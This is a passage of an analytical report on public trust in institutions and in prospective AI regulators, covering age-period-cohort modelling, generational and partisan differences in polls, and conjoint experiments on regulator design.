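In *Declines in Trust in Others and Confidence in Institutions Among American Adults*, Twenge, Campbell and Carter (2014) analysed data from 37,493 adults in the General Social Survey (GSS), which began in 1972, and 101,633 students surveyed in their last year of high school between 1976 and 2012. They concluded that the decline was mainly a period effect. Generation made some difference to confidence in institutions, but the least confident generation was the Baby Boomers, born in the two decades after the Second World War, rather than the youngest adults. Confidence was also lowest when poverty was high, which fits the view that events drove the decline.

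The type of model they used tends to produce that answer, however, as Bell and Jones (2017) explain in *The hierarchical age–period–cohort model*. The model treats age as an explained influence, and the differences between survey years and between cohorts as partly unexplained. The fitting procedure keeps the unexplained part as small as possible. A steady trend produces much larger extremes across a century of birth years than across 40 years of surveys, so the procedure tends to attribute the trend to the survey years and adjust the age effect to compensate.

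Bell and Jones demonstrated this with simulated data, for which they knew the right answer. They used one formula, with a trend over survey years, to generate two sets of 20,000 observations. One set imitated a normal series of polls, with people aged 20 to 60 answering between 1990 and 2010. For this set, the model correctly attributed the trend to the period. The other set imitated a study of people born between 1930 and 1965, who answered at ages from 20 to 60. For this set, the model wrongly attributed the same trend to cohorts. The result for the polls was correct only because the true trend happened to be the kind the model tends to find.

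*Clarifying hierarchical age-period-cohort models* defends these models against an earlier round of the criticism. It argues that they perform well when their basic assumptions are satisfied, and that Bell and Jones applied them to data that violate those assumptions. This reply is fair in principle, but the assumptions are hard to inspect. *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models* (2019) shows that treating two of the three effects as random imposes a constraint that depends on the size of the bends in the true effects. Researchers do not choose this constraint and cannot write it as a simple formula.

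The finding of Twenge and her colleagues is therefore weaker evidence than their sample sizes suggest, though it may still be correct. Their figures for school leavers are stronger evidence, because everyone in that survey is about the same age and no model is needed to remove the effect of ageing. According to San Diego State University, where Twenge works, the share of school leavers who approved of the job large corporations were doing was 40% in the mid-1970s, 48% in the early 1990s, 54% in 2000–2002 and 33% in 2010–2012. Approval rose for 25 years and then fell by 21 points in ten years, which would not have happened if each generation were simply more distrustful than the last. The timing of the fall suggests a reaction to the financial crisis.

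In *Confidence in Institutions*, a more recent analysis published on a personal website, the data scientist Allen Downey (2026) examined the GSS questions about "the people running" 13 institutions. Downey counts both "a great deal" and "only some" as confidence, so the percentages are far higher than Gallup's. For Congress, the total fell from about 80% in the early 1970s to below 50%. The estimated cohort effect barely changes among people born between 1900 and 1950, then rises consistently for people born from the 1960s onwards, which seems at first to contradict the popular story.

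Yet each of these later generations entered adulthood less confident in Congress than the one before. About 80% of people born in the 1960s and 1970s expressed confidence as young adults. The figure was closer to 70% for those born in the 1980s and 1990s and is below 70% for those born in the 2000s. As in the invented example, the two results are compatible because young adults start out less confident than their parents were at that age, but more confident than their parents are now.

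The rising cohort effect may not be a cohort effect at all. In the technical description of the model, Downey lists the absence of any age term as a limitation. Fosse's algebra shows what follows. With age replaced by P − C, the original equation becomes:

Y = μ + (α + π)P + (γ − α)C

A model with only period and cohort terms therefore estimates γ − α, the cohort effect minus the age effect, as its "cohort" effect. In the account where ageing and bad events both lower trust, generations do not differ and people lose 5 points per 20 years as they age, but the model would still give a cohort effect of 0 − (−5) = +5. It would give +5 even if younger generations were less trusting, as in the account where ageing lowers trust by 10 points and each cohort starts 5 points lower.

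Downey warns against concluding that younger generations are more confident in Congress, and suggests that 18-year-olds may start with an idealised picture of government from civics classes, which experience then erodes. This explanation is based on age rather than generation, and it would also account for the shape of the curve if most of the disillusion happens before about 40. The GSS has only interviewed people born in 2000 while they were young and hopeful, whereas people born before 1930 were already over 40 when the survey began. Downey also suggests that young people may expect less of Congress and so say "some confidence" more readily.

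The results also vary a great deal from one institution to another:

| Confidence in the people running | Period effect | Cohort effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Congress and the executive branch | Falling | Flat at first, rising among people born since about 1960 |
| The Supreme Court | Falling steeply since 2015 | Rising until people born around 1960, then gradually falling |
| The military | Gradually rising | Gradually falling |
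| Organised religion | Falling | Falling |
| Organised labour | Almost flat since the 1980s | Rising among people born after 1940 |
| The press | Falling | Almost none |

The falling cohort effects for the Supreme Court and the military could reflect either generational distrust or age, because a model without age would produce the same falling lines if people come to trust courts and armies more as they grow older. Downey offers a generational explanation for the Court, suggesting that older Americans may associate it with landmark civil rights decisions and younger ones with partisan conflict over appointments. Organised religion is a better candidate for generational change, because younger generations are also less likely to belong to a religion or attend services. Organised labour may be another, though younger generations have more confidence in it.

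None of the 13 questions is about a regulator. The closest is about the executive branch, but as Downey points out, nobody knows whether respondents are thinking of the president or of federal agencies.

### The case for lasting distrust

According to the formative-years hypothesis, people adopt most of their political attitudes between about 15 and 25 and keep them largely regardless of what happens later. Valgarðsson (2024), in *The recession generation?*, traces the modern version to the sociologist Karl Mannheim in 1928 and sets out why it might explain falling trust. Two studies that repeatedly questioned the same people found that their trust changed most in early adulthood. After that, events moved it only briefly before it returned to its usual level. Average trust has nevertheless fallen for decades in several countries. If individuals hardly change, much of the fall must come from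 distrustful young adults replacing more trusting people who die. An AI regulator in such a country could expect its conduct to make a lasting impression mainly on people under 25.

Valgarðsson looked for this effect in Greece, Iceland, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain, where it should have been easiest to find because the 2008 financial crisis had caused trust in parliament and politicians to collapse. People born between about 1983 and 1993 spent much of their formative years in the crisis, so they should have remained less trusting than both older and younger people. Valgarðsson used the Eurobarometer, a regular survey of European opinion, for 1997 to 2022, along with two longer series. To get round the identification problem, Valgarðsson assumed that age has the same effect on everyone within each of four age groups (under 25, 25 to 34, 35 to 64, and 65 and over).

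The raw figures gave some support for the idea of a "recession generation". In Greece and Spain, this cohort was the least trusting after the crisis, and it still trusted parliament less than most other ages did in 2022. In Italy and Portugal, the crisis seemed to reduce trust about equally at all ages. Once the statistical model allowed for age and survey year, the expected dip appeared in only three of ten combinations of country and survey, and was slight in all three. Valgarðsson calls the result inconclusive.

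This counts against the hypothesis, though not decisively. A dip among people born in one decade is a bend in the trend across birth years, which surveys can in principle detect, so the identification problem alone does not explain why the dip was so faint. But the surveys included few people younger than the recession generation, so the comparison was imprecise. Valgarðsson adds that the crisis was only one of many political events in that generation's lives, and that an average for the whole cohort could hide a larger effect among the poor.

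How a generation's trust responds to a crisis may also depend on the kind of crisis. Lu's *Political Trust in Times of Crises* reports preliminary results from 39 Eurobarometer surveys in 25 EU countries. Younger cohorts' trust was more vulnerable than older cohorts' to economic and pandemic crises, but more resilient during refugee crises. If these results hold up, describing a generation as simply trusting or distrustful makes little sense.

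Epidemics provide much better evidence for the effect of formative years. Eichengreen, Saka and Aksoy (2024), in *The Political Scar of Epidemics*, found that people who lived through an epidemic between the ages of 18 and 25 had persistently lower confidence in political institutions and leaders. They linked answers from 750,000 people in 142 countries to a database of epidemics since 1970, according to *Political scar of epidemics*, a summary from the London School of Economics (LSE). This design avoids much of the identification problem because epidemics struck different countries in different years, so people of the same age in the same survey year differed in their exposure. LSE's *Young people trust governments less after exposure to an epidemic* (2020) reports that the effect faded only gradually and lasted about two decades.

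If COVID-19 worked the same way, people who were 18 to 25 in 2020 would trust governments less until about 2040. But Eichengreen and colleagues found that the effect did not extend to most other institutions. The main exception was public health systems, which have to deal with epidemics directly. By analogy, a new AI regulator might escape the distrust left by the pandemic, unless people see it as an arm of the government. A badly handled AI disaster could damage its standing with a whole cohort for much longer.

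The remaining evidence for a generational decline is that young people start adulthood with less trust than earlier generations did. Karsten and Horta Herranz (2025), in *Are Democracies Loosing Young People?*, report from the World Values Survey that young people's trust in governments, parliaments and parties declined between 1989 and 2023, to below 20%. In Austria, the share of 16- to 26-year-olds who trust parliament fell from 56% in 2020 to 41% in 2025, according to The International's *Democracy Monitor 2025*, although 89% still considered democracy the best form of government. But if older people lost trust at the same time, the cause is more likely to be events that affected all ages than a difference between generations.

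The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich democracies, asks all ages. OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026) compares 18 countries over three surveys, and the results are awkward for anyone who thinks the young have given up on government:

| Trust in the national government (%) | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
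| Aged 18–29 | 37 | 39 | 42 |
| Aged 50 and over | 47 | 43 | 44 |

The gap in trust between younger and older people shrank from ten points to two in four years. It was five points across all the OECD countries surveyed in 2025, and in six of them, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, young people were more trusting than older people. In Australia, 60% of people under 30 trusted the government, compared with 45% of those aged 50 and over.

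By 2025, about a third of the people in the under-30 age group in 2021 had turned 30, and younger people had replaced them. If the remaining two-thirds had kept their opinions, the newcomers would have had to be about 15 points more trusting than the people they replaced to raise the average by five points. Either many young adults changed their minds, or a much more trusting cohort was coming of age during and after the pandemic. A change of mind would fit the formative-years hypothesis, according to which opinions move easily at that age. These figures are much harder to reconcile with the claim that today's young adults have already settled into lifelong distrust.

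## Whom people of different ages would trust to oversee AI

Most Americans want their government to do more to regulate AI, and most doubt that it would regulate AI well. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March 2026, in which 74% said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, in which 67% had "not too much" or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in August 2024. If the two polls describe the same public, at least 41% of adults hold both views (74% + 67% − 100%).

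Few people have strong confidence in the government on AI. Among Pew's respondents, 1% had a great deal of confidence, 4% had quite a bit and 20% had some. The growth in distrust since 2024 came entirely from an increase in the share of the public with no confidence at all, from 21% to 26%.

Other polls also show demand for regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% thought it had done too much. In a Fox News poll of registered voters, 77% said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address the issue (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

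People can want regulation and doubt the regulator without contradicting themselves. Pew asked whether the government would regulate "effectively", which is a question about performance. Wanting the government to regulate is closer to believing that it has the right to, which is perceived legitimacy. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 80% of 1,690 adults would give the federal government authority to block a risky AI system. Many of them must doubt that it would use this power well. Anna, the recruiter who thought little of her regulator's leaders but obeyed its order, would probably also support giving the government this power while doubting that it would use it well.

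Respondents give up nothing by expressing such support, though, and some of it disappears when a question mentions a trade-off. Fathom, an AI governance non-profit, found that support for international cooperation on AI dropped from 47% to 34% if the United States would have to cede control, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds*. An 80% majority for blocking risky systems might also shrink if a regulator blocked one that people used every day.

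### The president's party

Democrats are now more likely than Republicans to doubt the government's ability to regulate AI, a reversal of the earlier pattern. The table, from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, shows the share of each party with little or no confidence in the government to do this. Each party includes independents who lean towards it.

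| Little or no confidence in (%) | Republicans 2024 | Republicans 2026 | Democrats 2024 | Democrats 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70 | 61 | 54 | 74 |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60 | 53 | 59 | 65 |

Joe Biden was president during the first survey and Donald Trump during the second. Both times, people in the president's party had more confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. Even so, 54% of Democrats under Biden and 61% of Republicans under Trump lacked confidence. Party loyalty therefore helps explain which party doubts the government more, but not why most people in both parties doubt it.

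Overall distrust rose because Democrats lost much more confidence than Republicans gained. Some Democrats may have been judging what the new administration had done about AI, and others may simply have disliked the president. The survey results cannot distinguish between these reasons. Opinions of AI companies also divided along party lines, although the election had not changed who ran them. Perhaps people had come to associate the companies with the administration.

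If people see an AI regulator as the president's, it will probably lose the trust of one party's supporters and gain the trust of the other's whenever the presidency changes parties. Giving its leaders terms that outlast a presidency might help, but Supreme Court justices serve for life and the parties still differ widely in their confidence in the Court.

In a September poll of 2,140 adults, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% trusted the Republicans more (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The poll was run by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC.

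Party also affects answers about regulating AI, but the effect depends on whether the question asks about the government's record. In Quinnipiac's poll, 88% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans said the government was not doing enough. But in a Vanderbilt University poll, 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats supported regulating AI, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026). Some of the Democrats' dissatisfaction in the Quinnipiac poll was probably criticism of a Republican administration.

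### How young people's views of AI have changed

Young adults use AI the most and are the most likely to expect harm from it. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 66% of Americans under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. Yet 48% of those under 30 expect AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over.

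However, this age gap reflects older people's greater uncertainty, not greater hope. Among people aged 65 and over, 35% expected harm and 21% were unsure, compared with 48% and 8% of the under-30s. The remaining 44% in each group expected either a positive effect or an equal mixture of good and bad. Some of the older people who were unsure may come to share young people's pessimism as they learn more about AI.

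On a different question, young people have recently caught up with their elders. Since 2021, Pew has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. These are the results from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*:

| More concerned than excited (%) | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
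| Aged 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| Aged 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| Aged 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| Aged 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Concern among people over 30 rose mainly between 2022 and 2023. Concern among under-30s rose by another 16 points between 2024 and 2026. Many young adults must have changed their minds, because generational replacement is too slow to explain that rise. Only about a sixth of the age group changes in two years, so the newcomers would have had to be 96 points more concerned than the people they replaced.

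In surveys by Gallup and Bentley University, the share of under-30s who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026 (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). Across all ages, it was 39% in 2026. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 73% of under-30s expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, up from 61% two years earlier.

Polls conflict on whether young people worry about jobs more than older people do. Quinnipiac found that 81% of Generation Z adults (born between 1997 and 2008) expected fewer job opportunities, the highest share of any generation. But in a CBS News/YouGov poll from May 2026, younger people were somewhat less likely than older people to expect job losses. CBS News suggested that their familiarity with AI might explain this. The two polls were taken only two months apart and had opposite results, so a modest age gap in either one is weak evidence that one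 age group worries more.

### How much age matters for trust in AI's overseers

Young people's pessimism about AI doesn't show whether they would trust a regulator less. The most direct test would be to compare age groups' answers to Pew's question about confidence in government regulation. Pew's report breaks down chatbot use, awareness and expected harm by age, but not the answers to that question.

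Even if Pew published the figures, they could show only a fairly large gap. The margin of error is 4.3 points for the 723 respondents under 30 and 3 points for the 1,290 aged 65 and over, so a difference of less than about five points between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

Young people's party leanings alone would not create a gap that large. Harvard's spring poll found that under-30s favoured the Democrats by 43% to 32%. If young supporters of each party were as doubtful as their party as a whole, and other under-30s matched the national average, about 68% of under-30s would have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI. That is only one point above the figure for all adults.

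The CBS poll allows a less precise comparison between age groups. Two-thirds of the 2,064 adults surveyed said government policy probably or certainly would not make sure people use AI in appropriate ways. CBS News reports that majorities in every age group took this view.

Nor is the demand for regulation. Quinnipiac published its results by generation, including answers to a question about whether the people and organisations leading AI development represent the respondent's interests:

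| Generation (years of birth) | Government is not doing enough to regulate AI (%) | AI's leaders do not represent my interests (%) | Don't know enough about AI's leaders to say (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generation Z (1997–2008) | 78 | 52 | 39 |
| Millennials (1981–1996) | 75 | 56 | 37 |
| Generation X (1965–1980) | 76 | 46 | 47 |
| Baby Boomers (1946–1964) | 74 | 43 | 51 |
| Silent Generation (1928–1945) | 55 | 19 | 76 |

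The share who want the government to do more varies by only four points from Generation Z to the Baby Boomers. The oldest Americans are less likely to want this, mainly because 36% of them gave no opinion. Vanderbilt's poll also found almost no difference by age, with 56% of people aged 18 to 29 and 58% of those aged 65 and over supporting regulation.

Age groups differ more clearly in their trust in companies. In the Gallup and Bentley survey, 20% of under-30s had some or a lot of trust in businesses to use AI responsibly in 2026, compared with 27% of all adults. Among under-30s, that share was down from 30% a year earlier, and the share with no trust at all had risen from 29% to 41%. It will therefore probably be hard to get young people to trust any arrangement in which AI companies check themselves or seem to control the body that checks them.

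Young people are also wary of some government uses of AI. Quinnipiac found that 58% of Generation Z opposed the military's use of AI in surveillance for security purposes, compared with 36% of Baby Boomers. An oversight body with close ties to the military or intelligence services might have the expertise to test for serious dangers, but young people could find it harder to trust. Quinnipiac did not ask about this directly.

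### Experts, agencies or companies

Americans' choice of overseer depends a great deal on which options a pollster gives them. The polls below all asked about oversight of AI within a period of about a year, and their results appear to conflict:

- In October 2026, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported answers to a question that asked people to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI.
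- In the same month, MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) reported a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll of voters about regulation by a bipartisan government agency.
- In December 2025, Axios' *Americans are using and worrying about AI more than ever, survey finds* (2025) reported a Fathom survey about whom people trusted to make sure that AI develops with "proper guardrails".
- In the same month, Fox News reported a poll that asked voters who should oversee AI.

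| Poll | Independent experts (%) | Government (%) | AI or technology companies (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Navigator | 48 | 33 (a new federal agency) | 21 |
| Harvard CAPS/Harris | – | 74 (a bipartisan agency) | – |
| Fathom, 2025 | 55 | 42 (federal agencies) | 50 |
| Fox News | – | 26 (states), 24 (Congress), 11 (president) | 28 |

In the Fox News poll, 61% of voters chose some part of government to oversee AI. The technology industry was still the most popular single choice, because the poll listed state governments, Congress and the president separately. The results add up to nearly 100%, so independent experts were apparently not an option. Some voters who wanted overseers with technical knowledge may have chosen the industry because no other option suggested such knowledge.

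Navigator did offer independent experts "outside the government and artificial intelligence industry" as an option. They came first, but only 48% of people chose them, even though each person could choose three entities. Another option, an international organisation such as one run by the United Nations, was chosen by 21%, and 17% trusted nobody on the list. Navigator described the new agency as similar to the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines and much of the food supply. That comparison may have made an agency that does not exist easier to picture, but it may also have made the agency's popularity depend on what people think of the FDA.

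The 74% who favoured a bipartisan agency and the 33% who chose a new agency from Navigator's list may hold much the same opinion, since a person can support an agency and still trust three other entities more. The word "bipartisan" probably also raised support, because it removes one of the main reasons for distrust, that the other party might control the regulator. It is unclear whether a real agency could be bipartisan in practice. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reports that voters in political battlegrounds also overwhelmingly favoured a new federal agency.

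Fathom asked again in an online survey of 2,036 people in early 2026. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that respondents trusted independent experts and non-profit organisations most, ahead of technology companies, federal agencies and elected officials. Fathom's announcement, *Americans Want Trust, Accountability, and Independent Expertise as AI Guardrails*, describes the demand for independent expertise as consistent across age groups. If so, young and old people want the same sort of overseer, even though young people distrust companies more.

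Some of these organisations have an interest in the results. Fathom says philanthropists fund it and it refuses corporate donations, but its announcement links the survey to state bills that would create a system of independent verification for AI products. A public preference for independent experts helps supporters of those bills. Navigator Research offers "messaging guidance" along with its polls, so it has a reason to look for findings that campaigners can use. Stagwell, a marketing group, owns the firms that conducted the Harvard CAPS/Harris poll. Fathom and Navigator reached similar results separately, and these interests don't make the figures false. But sponsors choose the options respondents see, and that choice alone can change which option comes first.

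"Independent experts" also differs from "Congress" or "a federal agency" as an answer because it describes people's competence and freedom from outside interests without saying who would appoint them, pay them or enforce their conclusions. If the government did these things, the experts would become part of a government body. If AI companies paid them, people might doubt their independence. Nearly everyone can therefore support independent expertise while disagreeing about which organisation should provide it. In Verasight's poll, 89% wanted independent review of the most powerful AI systems before release. Verasight also found that 43% thought rules drafted by the industry would mainly benefit the companies, while 9% thought they would mainly protect the public.

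Asking people which overseers on a list they trust cannot show which features they value. A "bipartisan government agency," for example, differs from "the president" in structure, politics and likely expertise. To separate these influences, researchers need experiments that change one feature at a time.

### Britain and other countries

Views in Britain are similar. Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* reports that 89% of people surveyed by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, said independent regulation of AI was important. But 84% were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI, and 51% did not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest.

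These British answers show that people can doubt a regulator's integrity as well as its competence. Hiring better engineers would not reassure someone who thinks the government is on the companies' side. Strict rules about funding and about officials who take jobs in the industry might do more. The answers cover adults of all ages together, so they don't show whether young people feel differently.

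People in many countries trust their own country to regulate AI much more than Americans trust theirs. Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (2025) reports a spring 2025 survey of 25 countries, in which a median of 55% of adults trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively and 32% did not. Trust was 89% in India, about two-thirds or more in Germany, the Netherlands and Australia, and 22% in Greece. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on several international surveys, finds that people in Southeast Asia consistently trust their governments most on AI, while Europeans and North Americans are more sceptical.

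Party loyalty matters abroad as well, with supporters of the governing party more likely to trust their country to regulate AI in most of the countries Pew surveyed. In 19 of the 25 countries, people who felt more excited than concerned about AI were also more likely to trust their country to regulate it. This second pattern could be a problem for American regulators, since young Americans have become much less excited about AI. But it is only a correlation, so excitement may make people more trusting, or people who think their country will control AI well may feel freer to be excited about it.

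Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) found that in ten countries, adults aged 18 to 34 were more likely than those aged 50 and over to trust the United States to regulate AI. In Nigeria, for example, 82% of the younger group did, compared with 65% of the older group. Younger adults also tended to trust China more than older adults did on this question. These findings contradict the idea that young people are generally less willing to trust regulators, but they concern large powers rather than oversight bodies, and some of the differences may simply reflect younger people's warmer feelings towards those countries.

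Answers also depend on how the question is worded. In the international survey, 44% of Americans had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI, and 47% did not. In February 2026, only 25% had at least "some" confidence in the US government to do so. The gap probably doesn't reflect a collapse in trust, because confidence in the government on this question was already only 29% in August 2024, before the international survey. Perhaps people judge "the U.S." more generously than "the U.S. government", which brings particular politicians to mind.

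### A regulator that people have to imagine

The questions in these polls were about "the government", "federal agencies", "independent experts" or an agency that did not exist. Respondents were not given the name of a body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, told what it does and asked whether they trusted it, so the results measure trust in a regulator that each respondent had to imagine.

Survey respondents may imagine very different kinds of AI. When Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans which type of AI first came to mind, 29% mentioned chatbots and 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, while others thought of images, search engines or virtual assistants. Someone who pictures a homework chatbot would probably want different things from an AI regulator than someone who pictures a hostile robot, but both might tell a pollster that they have "not too much" confidence in the government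 to regulate AI.

People also give opinions on matters they know little about, unless a question makes it easy not to. When Quinnipiac asked who was leading AI development, it offered the option of not knowing enough to say, and 46% chose it. Only 7% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure about the government's ability to regulate AI. Americans are unlikely to know much more about AI regulation than about AI companies, so many of Pew's respondents were probably expressing a general opinion of the government.

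Views of foreign regulators support this explanation. In Pew's international survey, 43% of Americans trusted the European Union to regulate AI and 40% did not, nearly the same split as for their own country. Probably not all of the 83% who gave an opinion know enough about the EU's AI rules to judge them. People seem to answer based on their general opinion of the EU. In Poland, 61% of people with a favourable view of the EU trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 17% of those with an unfavourable view. In Turkey, the equivalent figures for the United States were 57% and 12%.

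Until people know something about a new AI body, they are likely to judge it by the government that created it and, in the United States, by the president's party as well. The strong support for a "bipartisan" agency suggests that the body's name and description could soften this at first. But a label that raises expectations may also make people more disappointed if the first appointments look partisan.

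An oversight body need not always share the government's reputation. The National Weather Service is popular even though few Americans trust the federal government it belongs to. But an AI safety institute has no daily forecasts to prove itself with, and most of what the public learns about it may come from news of a dispute or failure. If many people have no opinion of the institute before then, that news could shape their first one.

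## Experiments on what makes a regulator acceptable

Survey experiments can show which features of an overseer people value, but they are still uncommon in research on AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that nearly 60% used ordinary surveys, while 12.4% used survey experiments. Much of the evidence on fair procedure, openness and public participation therefore comes from other fields, such as school inspection and transport policy, and applies to AI only by analogy.

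### How a conjoint experiment works

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between proposals whose features vary at random. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people care more about an AI regulator's independence from ministers or about its power to fine companies. Each participant sees two proposed regulators side by side, picks one, and then does the same with several new pairs. For every proposal, a computer decides at random whether the regulator is independent and whether it can issue fines. After thousands of choices, the results of this invented experiment might be:

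| Proposed regulator | How often people chose it when they saw it |
| --- | --- |
| Independent, can issue fines | 64% |
| Independent, cannot issue fines | 52% |
| Under a minister, can issue fines | 48% |
| Under a minister, cannot issue fines | 36% |

On average, people chose the independent regulators 58% of the time (halfway between 64% and 52%) and the ones under a minister 42% of the time, so independence added 16 points. Regulators that could issue fines averaged 56%, and those that couldn't averaged 44%, a difference of 12 points. Researchers call these averages marginal means. Half of the independent regulators and half of those under a minister could issue fines, so that power can't explain why people chose the independent ones more often.

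If a pollster asked whether a regulator's independence and strong powers were important, most people would probably say yes to both. Asking them to choose between two regulators forces a trade-off when one is independent and only the other can issue fines. But people have to pick one even if they dislike both, so a regulator can be chosen often without having much support. And if people care most about who pays the regulator's staff, an experiment that leaves out funding won't reveal it.

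### Safety, government and international rules

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) applied this method to AI rules in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025, 14,239 adults each compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on the use of AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in their aim (people's safety or technological innovation), in who would develop the rules (government authorities or technology firms), and in whether the rules would be national or international.

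A proposal's aim had the largest effect on whether people chose it. They were 12.5 points more likely to choose one that aimed for safety instead of innovation. Government authority and international rules each made a difference of about 3 points.

Participants also rated each proposal from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support), and these ratings differed much less than their choices did. Lundgren and Tallberg's estimates imply an average rating of 4.8 for the most popular combination, international safety rules written by governments, and about 4.5 for the least popular, national innovation rules written by firms. Both are above the neutral point of 4, so even the least popular combination had mild support on average.

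The next table shows how many points each feature was worth in each country. A negative number means people tended to prefer the alternative, and a dagger marks a difference too small to rule out chance.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4† |
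| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0† | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0† | 1.6† | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3† | 10.5 | −4.0 |

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that people in all seven countries put safety first, but the evidence for China and India is weak. The preference in those two countries is statistically significant only without the weights that correct for who took the survey. Few Indians with little schooling took it, so the weights made some of them count about 17 times as much as the average respondent, and estimates that depend so heavily on a few people are imprecise.

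Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may care more about growth, and that Brazilians and South Africans may be more open to self-regulation because their states are less able to govern complex technology. These explanations are plausible, but seven countries are too few to test them.

Many participants seem to have chosen quickly. They picked the proposal listed first 55.8% of the time, so being listed first helped a proposal almost as much as having a safety aim. This did not distort the averages, because random assignment put safety proposals first as often as innovation proposals. About 39% of participants also failed a check on whether they read questions to the end. Those who passed had slightly stronger preferences.

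The preference for government over firms looks especially unsettled. It was 4.6 points for policing and 3.4 for warfare, but less than one point for the workplace. It was also stronger for the second and third subjects participants considered than for the first, where the published estimates imply a preference of only about half a point. Some participants may have formed their view of who should write the rules while answering the survey.

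Trust in government did not predict whether people supported AI regulation once Lundgren and Tallberg allowed for age, education, views of AI and other characteristics. That fits the American polls, in which many people who doubt the government's ability to regulate AI still want it to do more. But people who trusted their government had a stronger preference for government rules over self-regulation. Distrust may therefore affect whom people want as a regulator more than whether they want one. The effect is limited, though, since even people with high trust in technology firms slightly preferred government rules.

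Support for regulation rose with age. On a seven-point scale, it was 0.6 points higher among people aged 65 and over than among people aged 18 to 34 with similar characteristics, and 0.4 points higher among those aged 50 to 64. The average across all ages was 5.3, so even with this gap, young adults would still clearly favor regulation. American polls differ from this result, finding little or no gap between young adults and people in their sixties. The difference may come from the other six countries, or adjusting for education and income may have revealed a gap that doesn't appear in simple percentages.

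Lundgren and Tallberg compared the choices of people with different views of AI, political leanings and social positions, but not of different ages, so their results don't show whether young people would choose a different kind of regulator. Young Americans' preference for safety may have grown, but the evidence is indirect. People who saw AI as risky had a stronger preference for safety, and young Americans have become much more worried about AI since 2024.

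Preferences varied with social position. Among people with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs, the preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker than among people with none of these advantages, and the preference for government over firms was 8.6 points stronger. The officials who design AI regulators mostly belong to the advantaged group, so they could easily underestimate how much the public cares about safety.

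The experiment provides little evidence about how to design an actual oversight body. "Government authorities" could mean a minister's department or an independent agency, and the only private option was for technology firms to regulate themselves. Lundgren and Tallberg did not test third-party auditors, or powers such as fining a company or blocking the release of a model. They also measured preferences only once, and they expect those preferences to change as people gain experience of AI. They compare AI with nuclear energy, where major events have strongly affected public views on regulation.

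### Fair procedure and unwelcome decisions

Even a regulator that people would have chosen has to make decisions that some of them dislike. Tom Tyler, an American psychologist who studies why people obey the law, argues that people care about how an authority treats them as well as what it decides. They consider whether they could put their case (voice), whether the authority applied its rules evenly and considered the evidence (neutrality), whether it treated them with respect, and whether it explained its decision. The regulator that Anna reluctantly obeyed met most of these criteria.

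In *Scaling Up?*, Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) describe the theory that people who judge a procedure fair feel morally obliged to accept the result, even if it goes against them. This obligation is supposed to offset part of the disappointment of losing, without the expense of punishing or rewarding people. The theory treats fairness as a universal value, so it predicts much the same reaction from a 20-year-old as from a 70-year-old.

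Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022), in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, add that people see how an authority treats them as a sign of whether it cares about them. Having a say can give people that sign even when someone else speaks for them, as a lawyer does in court. An AI regulator can't hold a hearing for every chatbot user, but it could hear from groups that represent them.

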